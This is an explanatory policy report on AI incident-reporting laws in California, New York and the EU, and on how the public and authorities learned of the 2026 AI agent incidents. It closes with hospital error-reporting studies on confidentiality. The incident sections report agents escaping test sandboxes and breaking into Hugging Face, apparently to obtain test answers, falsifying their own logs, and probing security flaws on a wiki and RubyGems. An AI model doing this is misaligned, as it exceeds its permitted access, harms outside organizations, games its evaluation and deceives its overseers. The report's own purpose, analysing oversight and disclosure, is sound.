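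The exemption protects the reports themselves and does not mention the number received. Cal OES could publish that number every month without revealing anything about a company's technology. Publishing it would help a little, although a zero would still be ambiguous.

### How the thresholds rose during drafting

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt, after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. SB 53's definitions were originally much broader than those that became law, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows.

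In that version, any unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights was a critical safety incident, whether or not it led to an injury. Loss of control counted if it caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property". Deception of the developer did not have to be shown to increase catastrophic risk to count. The attorney general, rather than Cal OES, received the reports. The bill also required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, whereas the final law requires them to send confidential summaries. The committee proposed that the attorney general publish a yearly anonymized summary of incidents. The enacted law requires Cal OES to send its summary to the Legislature and the Governor, but does not tell it to publish the summary.

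Legislators made most of the cuts on September 5, 2025. According to the committee's September analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", in part by restricting certain incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed both the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and whistleblower protection for contractors. But they broadened the definition of catastrophic risk, which now involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries instead of more than 100.

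The Oakland case shows how much the new wording excludes. Under the July text, an agent that broke into a supplier's system and reprogrammed forty pumps would arguably have damaged property through a loss of control, because somebody has to pay to inspect and reset the pumps. If the agent had also doctored its logs, the company would have had to report that too, without having to estimate the effect on catastrophic risk. This near miss falls outside all three laws today, but under the July text the California attorney general would probably have received a report of it within 15 days.

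There is a good argument for one of these changes, the test of how serious an incident must be. Under the July wording, many of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating might have been critical safety incidents, and an emergency-management office could not have usefully read that many reports. Some test of seriousness was necessary, although "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a demanding one.

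That argument doesn't extend to the theft of model weights. Such thefts would presumably be rare, and a state that worries about catastrophic misuse of AI should want to know when somebody has stolen a frontier model. There seems to be little reason to make the state wait for an injury, particularly since the thief could be using the weights in another country, where the developer might never learn who got hurt.

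The broader text might never have become law. Wiener told KQED that he and the Governor had worked hard to produce a bill that was meaningful "and that he would sign". According to the floor analysis, the trade associations still opposed the September version unless legislators amended it further, while Anthropic supported it. Anthropic argued that without such a law, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their own safety and disclosure programs to compete.

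### Proposals to widen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. A month earlier, it had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, which Cal OES judged to be below the reporting threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, called OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the company's opposition to 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year was SB 1047, not SB 53. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 to ask for state rules that matched federal and international ones and to warn about the costs of fragmented regulation. The letter did not name SB 53. Diario TI reasonably concludes that OpenAI changed its emphasis and had no documented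 opposition to SB 53 to withdraw.

OpenAI proposes requiring "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents", according to a LinkedIn post quoted by Engadget. It uses "serious incidents" to mean conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing internal controls.

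This would close one gap, because it would plainly cover models that a company is still training or testing. The word "could" may even include attempts that fail. But the quoted sentence requires companies to *monitor* for these events, and doesn't mention reporting them to Cal OES or the public. Legislators might well add a duty to report, and OpenAI might well accept one.

The definition is also closely modeled on the Hugging Face case, in which agents obtained another company's data. The Oakland agent got past the pump supplier's security and changed dose settings. It is debatable whether the agent compromised any *confidential information*, but most people would consider the altered doses the more serious problem. A threshold covering unauthorized changes to other people's systems would include both cases.

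A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the statute correctly, but few of the law's critics want every incident reported. The dispute is about break-ins by a company's own AI agents.

The request does not seem to have changed the law yet. The 15-day deadline still stood in November 2026, when the Governor's panel recommended shortening it. That month, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote in a Carnegie Endowment report that California will need to ensure that the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents."

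### New York's version

New York's law was also narrowed, but only after the Legislature had passed it. In September 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's, since legislators had largely preserved its stiff fines. Hochul signed it that December on the condition that it be changed. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in an accompanying memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53, so descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are often out of date.

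New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, and so has the same gaps. It applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two states also require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

The two laws differ most visibly in their deadlines. New York allows 72 hours, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the shorter deadline a marked departure from California's law. The starting point may matter as much as the length. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. In the earlier example, they would start on March 3, not at the committee's meeting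 on March 20, if the engineers had good grounds to believe on March 3 that their model had injured somebody. New York's 24-hour duty for imminent danger is the same as California's and has the same gap.

Reports go to a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. But the attorney general enforces the incident reporting requirement, and can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office can impose penalties only for other failures, such as not filing a disclosure statement. As in California, only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, and private citizens cannot sue.

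Large developers must file those disclosure statements, which name the company's owners, to operate in New York. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed. Large developers also pay the office's running costs, which gives it a steadier source of money for reading reports than California's system has. California pays for its system from general state funds, so it must compete with wildfire response for money. According to the floor analysis, Cal OES might need a few million dollars a year.

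New York's office has more freedom to share reports than Cal OES. It may pass them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The act doesn't define "other governmental entities" or limit the phrase geographically. It plainly includes other states and might include foreign governments, although the drafters may have had only American agencies in mind. New York officials may consider trade secrets and security before sharing reports, while California officials must. Unlike Cal OES, the New York office also has express permission to share the summaries of risk from internal use.

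The public sees no more in New York than in California. Incident reports are exempt from New York's Freedom of Information Law, and the exemption expressly still applies when another government body receives a report, though a federal agency would apply federal law. The exemption for internal-use summaries seems to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore not exempt, but a court would probably treat the reference as a slip, since the act also provides for submitting them "confidentially".

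From January 2028, a year later than in California, New York's office must produce a yearly aggregated report. The report goes to the Governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior members of two committees. The office must also recommend any changes to the law that it thinks necessary. Neither state's exemption covers these aggregated reports, so the public should be able to obtain them even though neither law requires their publication.

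Both states may let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if one is ever created. In California, the federal rule need not involve any report to the state, and the developer doesn't have to send Cal OES a copy, so Cal OES might stop receiving reports from developers that chose this route. New York requires the developer to send its office a copy at the same time as the federal report.

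New York's largest advantage in openness is so far only potential. The office can make regulations, and the act authorizes it to consider further "reporting or publication requirements", including for information after a critical safety incident. It could require companies to publish an account of an incident once the danger had passed, while the raw report stayed exempt. A similar change in California would need new legislation, because Cal OES's rulemaking authority under the reporting section is limited to recognizing equivalent federal rules. It is unclear whether New York's office will use its power, particularly given the Governor's concern about broad obligations.

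New York's law is less open than California's on whistleblowing. California's SB 53 protects employees who warn the attorney general or federal authorities about catastrophic risks, and it requires the attorney general to report on those warnings each year in anonymized form. New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. If a New York company wrongly decided that an incident was not reportable, an employee who disagreed would have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

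Illinois also has a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Ziosi and colleagues name Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired a similar framework, so the Illinois bill likely includes some duty to report incidents. But the resemblance isn't enough to treat Illinois as a third reporting regime, because a state can copy California's safety frameworks and transparency reports without copying its incident section. Even a copied section could have a different threshold or recipient, as New York's experience shows.

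| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four kinds of critical safety incident; two require death or bodily injury, one requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and one requires deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
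| Recipient | Cal OES; the 24-hour notice goes to any appropriate authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the 24-hour notice goes to any appropriate authority |
| Onward sharing | Optional, to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies; officials must first weigh trade secrets and security | Optional, to other governmental entities; officials may weigh trade secrets and security |
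| Publication | Reports exempt from public-records law; yearly anonymized summary to the Legislature and the Governor from 2027 | Reports exempt from public-records law; yearly anonymized summary to the Governor and legislative leaders from 2028; the office may add publication duties by regulation |

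## Who was told, and when, about the AI incidents of 2026?

New York's law takes effect too late for the incidents of 2026, so of the three laws only the EU's and California's could apply to them. In five episodes that year, AI agents used or broke into a computer system belonging to someone outside the company running them. The public learned of four of these episodes between July 16 and September 11, and Anthropic was the only developer to disclose its own case before anyone else did.

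### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the test's answers.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates the start of the attack to July 9. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 places the attack on Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. On July 16 it announced the breach and said it had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day. The Record considered it unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

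The European Commission learned of the incidents before the public did, but perhaps by only a day. On July 31, officials in Brussels said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them "bilaterally before they become public", The Indian Express reported. OpenAI presumably did so on July 20 or 21, because it announced the incident on July 21 and did not yet know on July 16 that its agents were involved. It also filed a formal report on the intrusion with the AI Office, according to Euractiv.

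In the United States, KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, a description that could cover almost any agency.

At an August 10 legislative hearing scheduled before the news broke, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Because the intrusion caused no injury or catastrophe, it could have qualified only under the category for deceiving the developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and reported on August 26 that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That finding alone would not make the incident reportable, because the deception must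 also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Cal OES has not publicly explained how it weighed the falsified logs.

If the intrusion had met the threshold, OpenAI would have had until August 4, counting from July 20, to report it to Cal OES. That deadline was two weeks after OpenAI announced the intrusion publicly. The report might have contained details that the announcement left out, but the state could already have learned of the intrusion from the announcement.

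State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident, though nobody can now test that claim. A former OpenAI employee argued more modestly that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

OpenAI called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, praised OpenAI's cooperation and said he strongly believed it had no malicious intent.

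OpenAI's announcement did not say what data the agents had reached or how long they had access. Although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, it limited METR and Redwood's investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. So the most thoroughly documented incident of the year still has no independent account of what OpenAI knew before July 20. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

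### Anthropic's three intrusions

During cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had connected to the internet by mistake, its Claude models got into the systems of three outside organizations.

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the earliest of these tests dated back to April. Anthropic does not seem to have noticed the intrusions at the time. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at the company, told the August 10 hearing that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of what had happened at Hugging Face, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic told the public on July 30. If the review began after OpenAI's announcement of July 21, the company found the intrusions, briefed the Commission and disclosed them publicly within nine days.

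Guru said that Anthropic had immediately halted its testing, notified the affected organizations and its partners, and asked an outside group to review the matter. She also gave the company's own assessment that the intrusions had not affected any customer data and that the safeguards on Claude's public versions would have blocked this behavior.

Anthropic held the evidence for about three months without knowing what was in it. A public announcement by its rival OpenAI prompted it to look. A confidential report from OpenAI to the AI Office would not have done so by itself, because Article 55 does not require the AI Office to warn other developers. The AI Office might have chosen to warn them anyway, but it would have had to guess which companies might have the same problem, and Anthropic was better able to judge that about itself.

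The three intrusions did not lead to a report in California either. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover them.

### The German wiki

From May 11 to July 2, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems posted messages to one another on DseWiki, a dormant German site for software developers.

Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed what the agents had done. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. Most of the edits were harmless chatter, links and saved results, but some agents tried to get around their restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site.

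Reuters tied OpenAI to the episode on Friday, September 4, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and had chosen not to disclose it. According to NDTV, OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That reasonably describes most of the edits, but it is less convincing for the agents that looked for security flaws. The site's owner might have wanted to hear about the other edits too.

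News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the European Commission about the hijacked German wiki. On September 7 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Reuters, in a story that CNA carried, said the report concerned the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* followed Reuters. But on September 18 Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion and not the wiki.

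Regnier's quoted words fit either version. As EFE translated them, he said that the Commission was fully aware of "the incident" and then that it had received "an incident report" from OpenAI. He did not say that the report was about the incident. Euractiv's version links to its own story about the same remarks, so the disagreement may only be about what he meant at the press briefing. The more natural reading is that he meant the wiki, because he was responding to the news about it. But Euractiv was in touch with a Commission spokesperson again before September 18 and did not change its version. The conflict is unresolved, though the Commission could settle it by clarifying what the report covered.

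Regnier also refused to say when the report arrived, which matters for judging whether OpenAI reported on time. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, whose longest deadline for a first report is 15 days. A report sent in September was late if the episode counted as serious and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for several weeks before September 5. If the episode did not count as serious, no deadline applied.

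There may be good reasons not to publish the text of a report about misbehaving agents, but there is much less reason to withhold which incident it concerns and when it arrived. Without those two facts, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether OpenAI complied, which is one of the less obvious drawbacks of confidentiality.

### RubyGems and the Medicare portal

In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers say some of the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw.

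The researchers published their account on September 11. Until then OpenAI had said nothing about the episode in public, and it is not known when the company found out. In its reply, OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the security flaw. The AI Office knew about the episode by September 18 and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report.

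OpenAI initially decides whether the researchers' account or its own is correct, and so whether there was anything to report.

The Australian episode is much less well documented than the other four. It involved a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reportedly, it took place in June and the Australian government learned of it on September 10. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* also lists Australian sites among the targets of escaped agents but gives no dates. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government about an incident, though Australian law may have required someone to inform the Australian government.

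### How long each audience waited

| Episode | When it happened | When the developer knew | When an authority knew | When the public knew, and from whom | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | July 20, by OpenAI's account | Law enforcement by July 16, from Hugging Face; the Commission by July 21, from OpenAI | July 16, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on July 21, from OpenAI | 7 days to the first news; 12 days to OpenAI's role |
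| Anthropic's three intrusions | From April | Probably between July 21 and July 30 | The Commission by July 30 | July 30, from Anthropic | 91 to 120 days from the earliest |
| DseWiki | May 11 to July 2 | Weeks before September 5, according to Reuters | The Commission by September 7, if the report was about the wiki | September 4, from Reuters and outside researchers | 116 days from the start; 64 from the end |
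| RubyGems | May | Not known | The Commission by September 18; no formal report | September 11, from outside researchers | 103 to 133 days |
| Medicare portal | June | Not known | The Australian government on September 10, reportedly | No confirmed date | 72 to 101 days to the government |

Where only the month of an event is known, the lag is a range calculated from the first and last days of that month. The date used for the wiki slightly favors OpenAI's critics, because The Next Web describes the case as taking shape publicly over the two weeks before September 7.

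Hugging Face had by far the shortest lag, which does not seem to owe much to the law. It is a technology company with a security team that was able to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and it noticed within days. If the agents had spent that July weekend on DseWiki, a dormant wiki with nobody to notice them, the public might well have waited until September to learn of that incident too.

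The lags also differ from those the statutes measure, which start when the developer becomes aware of an incident. By that measure, OpenAI took about a day in the Hugging Face case, and Anthropic took at most nine days for its three intrusions. Both would have met California's 15-day deadline, had it applied. Anthropic's long delay came before it knew about the intrusions. Shortening the deadline, as Governor Newsom's panel has proposed, would not reduce that part of the delay, but a duty to search old test logs might.

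Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, made a similar point to a small group of journalists in Lisbon in November. She said the companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Secrecy or the threshold?

In California, this history is mostly about incidents that companies did not have to report, rather than about secret reports. The law had not required OpenAI to send Cal OES a report on Hugging Face, so the public-records exemption was not the main obstacle for a journalist seeking one. By Mission Local's account, Anthropic's intrusions and the German wiki also fell outside the law. If legislators had repealed the exemption in January 2026 but left the reporting threshold unchanged, the public would probably have learned nothing more about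 any of these incidents from the state.

New York's RAISE Act would have made no difference either, even if it had been in force, because it uses California's definition.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for reporting when the law passed. If legislators expected only more dangerous future models to trigger reports, then the lack of reports under the law in the summer of 2026 was partly by design. That design looks worse now that the models have broken into other companies without causing any known deaths.

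CalMatters reported that on September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings.

Europe's reporting threshold is vague enough that OpenAI could report one episode, leave out another and arguably be right both times. Because reports are confidential, outsiders could not check whether it was. But the Commission did receive a report before July 21, when it had no power to fine companies for staying silent. This is weak evidence that a confidential channel can get a company to report early, since OpenAI was about to disclose publicly anyway.

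A company's own threshold can have the same effect as a legal one. OpenAI did not disclose what happened with the wiki because it did not consider the episode a security incident. On September 16, it published a new framework for deciding what to disclose, along with six more cases of unexpected model behavior, the earliest from October 2025. OpenAI said these were an initial set and did not reflect the full range or severity of what the framework covers.

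California eventually learned much more through its attorney general than through its reporting law. Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI admitted the more than 80 losses of control to his office. Investigators can ask questions that no reporting form contains, but they usually start after an incident has become public. In this case, Hugging Face and OpenAI had already published the facts that gave Bonta's office a reason to investigate.

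Outsiders broke the news in three of the four cases with a known public date. Hugging Face was the victim of its incident, and independent researchers uncovered the wiki and RubyGems episodes. This list contains only incidents that became public, so it does not show that outsiders find three-quarters of all AI incidents. It would omit a break-in that a developer reported to the AI Office and the two fixed quietly, or one that the developer noticed and told nobody about. The five episodes show that outsiders caught things the reporting laws missed, but they cannot show how often confidential reporting works.

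### The Commission's inquiry

Commission officials first spoke about the two companies' incidents on July 31, when one official said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August.

On October 9 Virkkunen described those requests to the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. She said the requests had gone to the providers of the most advanced models worldwide and covered, among other subjects, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the speech. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen also told the panel about incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluation organizations, so the problem extended beyond the two companies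 that had attracted most of the attention.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews story, the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission had not found a violation at that stage.

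The companies can argue that the AI Act does not cover testing before release. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is sensible, but it is unclear whether the Act contains it, and a court may have to decide.

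On November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies "always have to report to us if there is an incident" and that the Commission had seen such reports, but that the reports did not give it the whole picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

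That is a striking admission from the official responsible for the reporting system, three months after its enforcement powers took effect. The authority running such a system should at least know how many incidents there have been. But Virkkunen's "always" is broader than the Act, which requires companies to report only *serious* incidents and so was never going to produce a complete count of the others.

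In the latest report, apparently from December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

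Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though they acknowledged that the Act has exemptions for research. This case would rest on the duty to assess and mitigate risks, which expressly covers a model's development, rather than on the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission could then fine OpenAI or Anthropic without deciding whether a company has to report an incident that began as a test.

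## Do people report more when reports are kept confidential?

AI companies' reports to the European Commission were confidential, and Virkkunen still complained that they did not give the whole picture. Defenders of confidentiality can reply that the companies would have written even less for publication. Researchers can't check this for AI, because none of the three laws makes companies publish their reports. Hospitals are a better test because many US states have long required them to report serious harm, some states tell the public more than others, and researchers can count the harm independently from patients' medical records.

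### Two systems for two kinds of error

In *To Err Is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, proposed two separate reporting systems for medical errors. Its committee thought a single system would struggle to both hold hospitals accountable and help them learn.

One system would require hospitals to send state governments standardized reports of deaths and serious injuries that resulted from medical care. The states would investigate, act where necessary and publish the results of their analyses. The committee thought the public had a right to know about unsafe conditions, and that hospitals' requests for confidentiality seemed inappropriate when the harm was this serious. It also expected such events to be hard to conceal.

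The other system would be voluntary and would collect errors that caused little or no harm. Hospitals and their staff would report in confidence, nobody would face a fine over a particular case, and the law would keep the reports out of lawsuits. By pooling reports from many hospitals, analysts could spot patterns of error too rare for any one hospital to recognize.

Under this scheme, the forty pumps the Oakland technician caught in time would be reported to the confidential system, and the death in Lyon to the public one.

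The committee had little evidence that confidentiality increases reporting. It found that people suspected underreporting in every program, mandatory or voluntary, and it listed confidentiality as one of several possible influences, along with clear definitions, training, and feedback that convinces staff somebody reads the reports. In one experiment, paying people to report raised the number of reports, but only while the payments lasted.

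### The confidential half becomes law

Congress set up voluntary reporting in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 and left mandatory reporting of most serious harm to the states. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), who audits federal health programs, has studied both kinds of reporting.

As HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) explains, a hospital can contract with a patient safety organization, a body that federal officials have approved to collect and analyze reports. Regulators and health insurers can't serve as these organizations. Material the hospital prepares for the organization and sends to it is privileged, so with few exceptions, a patient who sues the hospital can't obtain it by subpoena or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. The privilege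 doesn't cover the patient's medical record or bills, so a hospital can't hide the facts of a treatment by sending them to the organization.

The Act therefore makes it hard to use a report against the hospital that wrote it, but SB 53 does not protect AI companies in this way.

The organizations can pass reports on to a national network of databases. A contractor first removes anything that identifies the hospital or patient, and no federal health agency sees the identifiable version. Legal confidentiality has not been enough to get all of these reports into the network. It received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one organization told HHS OIG that it collected 500,000 a year. Only 3 of the 44 organizations that worked with hospitals sent the network any data.

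Some of the reasons were practical. The network accepts reports in only one format, and hospitals got little useful analysis back. HHS OIG's interviewees also described mistrust of the legal protections. State courts had interpreted the Act in conflicting ways, state inspectors had asked to see protected material, and some hospitals feared that the department would punish them for events they had shared with the network. HHS OIG interviewed only five organizations, four hospitals, and a few experts, so the interviews don't show how common this fear is. They do suggest that a confidentiality rule encourages reporting only to the extent that potential reporters trust it.

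The program has done better locally. In 2019 HHS OIG found that over half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent later events. The 80% figure reflects the hospitals' own judgment, and it doesn't show how many reports they would have made without the privilege.

The privilege may also have a drawback. Experts at a patient safety advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may be reporting events to these organizations solely to avoid disclosing them to patients and families, but HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. If it does, confidential reports would increase for a reason unrelated to candor.

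### Counting the harm that nobody reported

A low number of reports from hospitals could mean that little harm occurred or that staff reported little of it, and silence from Cal OES is just as ambiguous. Researchers address this by looking for harm in medical records and then checking which of those events staff reported.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the patients' records, and physicians reviewed the flagged records and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspector general asked the hospitals whether their internal incident reporting systems had captured each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which the systems had captured 40 (14%). Of the 18 events that led to death or permanent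 disability, staff had reported two.

These were internal reports, which a nurse or doctor sends to the hospital's own safety staff. Fear of publicity does not seem to be the main reason reports were missing. Administrators thought that staff had not considered 62% of the events reportable, often because there was no obvious mistake or the harm was a familiar side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. Falls are sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report them.

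This evidence is limited because the explanations came from administrators, who may not have known when a nurse kept quiet out of fear and had little reason to tell a federal inspector if they did. The hospitals may also have withheld some reports from the inspector general to keep them confidential, in which case the true capture rate was higher than 14%.

A companion study, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems*, found that hospitals had reported only 1% of the same events, or three events, to state systems. States required hospitals to report only about 12% of the events, 35 in the sample, so the 1% figure is not a compliance rate, though people often quote it as one. Three reports against 35 required is still a very poor record. Hospitals' internal systems had not identified most of the events missing from the state systems,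 so HHS OIG concluded that hospitals had more likely failed to notice the events than chosen not to report them.

Classen and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2011) found a similar gap when they reviewed records at three hospitals. Voluntary reports and a standard set of indicators based on billing data missed about 90% of adverse events.

HHS OIG repeated its work with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had not captured 49% of the harm events, and the inspector general could not tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The remaining 35% or so, which hospitals had definitely captured, is probably a real improvement on the 14% in the earlier study. But the new study also counted events that hospitals had found through other kinds of surveillance, so some of the rise may come from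 the broader measure. HHS OIG again attributed many of the gaps to narrow definitions of harm in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 harm events that hospitals knew about. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. State rules alone covered eight events, and hospitals reported one of those. Two of the seven they didn't report had contributed to patients' deaths. In one of those cases, a patient had waited five days for surgery to remove dying intestinal tissue.

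Confusion probably explains some of the missing reports. Some staff wrongly believed that an infection didn't meet the criteria, and others couldn't say whether anyone had filed a report, which HHS OIG counted as not reporting. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate. Even so, the study slightly weakens the 2012 explanation, because these hospitals had noticed the events and still did not report most of them.

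Hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 events to an outside body. That count excludes anything they sent to patient safety organizations, because the 2005 Act protects that information. The study that came closest to comparing mandatory with confidential reporting therefore lacks data on the most confidential reports.

### What hospital leaders expected

*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey that asked hospital chief executives and chief operating officers about public disclosure. It was conducted in six states in 2002 and 2003. Two states had mandatory reporting with public disclosure, two had mandatory reporting without it, and two had no mandatory system. Leaders at 203 of the 320 hospitals responded.

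Most respondents (69%) thought that a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting incidents *inside* the hospital. If they are right, publicity reduces both what the state learns and the information the hospital needs to fix its own problems. Of those surveyed, 79% expected more lawsuits, and 73% expected no effect or a negative effect on patient safety.

These answers are predictions from people whose hospitals would be harmed by publicity, and executives in any industry might say the same. There is also reason to distrust what they said about their own conduct. More than 90% said that their hospital would report an incident to the state if it involved serious injury. In the 2018 sample, hospitals reported one of the eight captured events that states required them to report. The two studies cover different hospitals, years and events, so the gap does not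 prove that the executives were wrong, but it is too large to take their answers at face value.

Weissman and colleagues found that 22% of leaders in states with public disclosure were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Perhaps leaders who had lived with publicity found it less frightening than they had expected, or perhaps those states had passed disclosure laws because their hospitals objected less. A news summary, *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*, adds that leaders in states with confidential reporting were more likely than those in states with public reporting to say they would report certain incidents. This is the most direct evidence in favor of confidentiality, though it compares answers about hypothetical cases.

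In a survey described in *Faulty reporting systems deter error reporting*, 88% of physicians said they would be more willing to report errors formally if the information were confidential and lawyers could not obtain it. But 45% did not know whether their organization had a system for reporting errors to improve patient safety, and stronger confidentiality would not help doctors who don't know where to report.

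### Minnesota and Pennsylvania

Comparing actual reports might seem better than using a survey. Minnesota and Pennsylvania both require hospitals to report. Minnesota publishes a yearly account that names each hospital and lists its events. Pennsylvania keeps the reports confidential, and HealthDay lists it among the states Weissman's team chose as examples of mandatory but confidential reporting.

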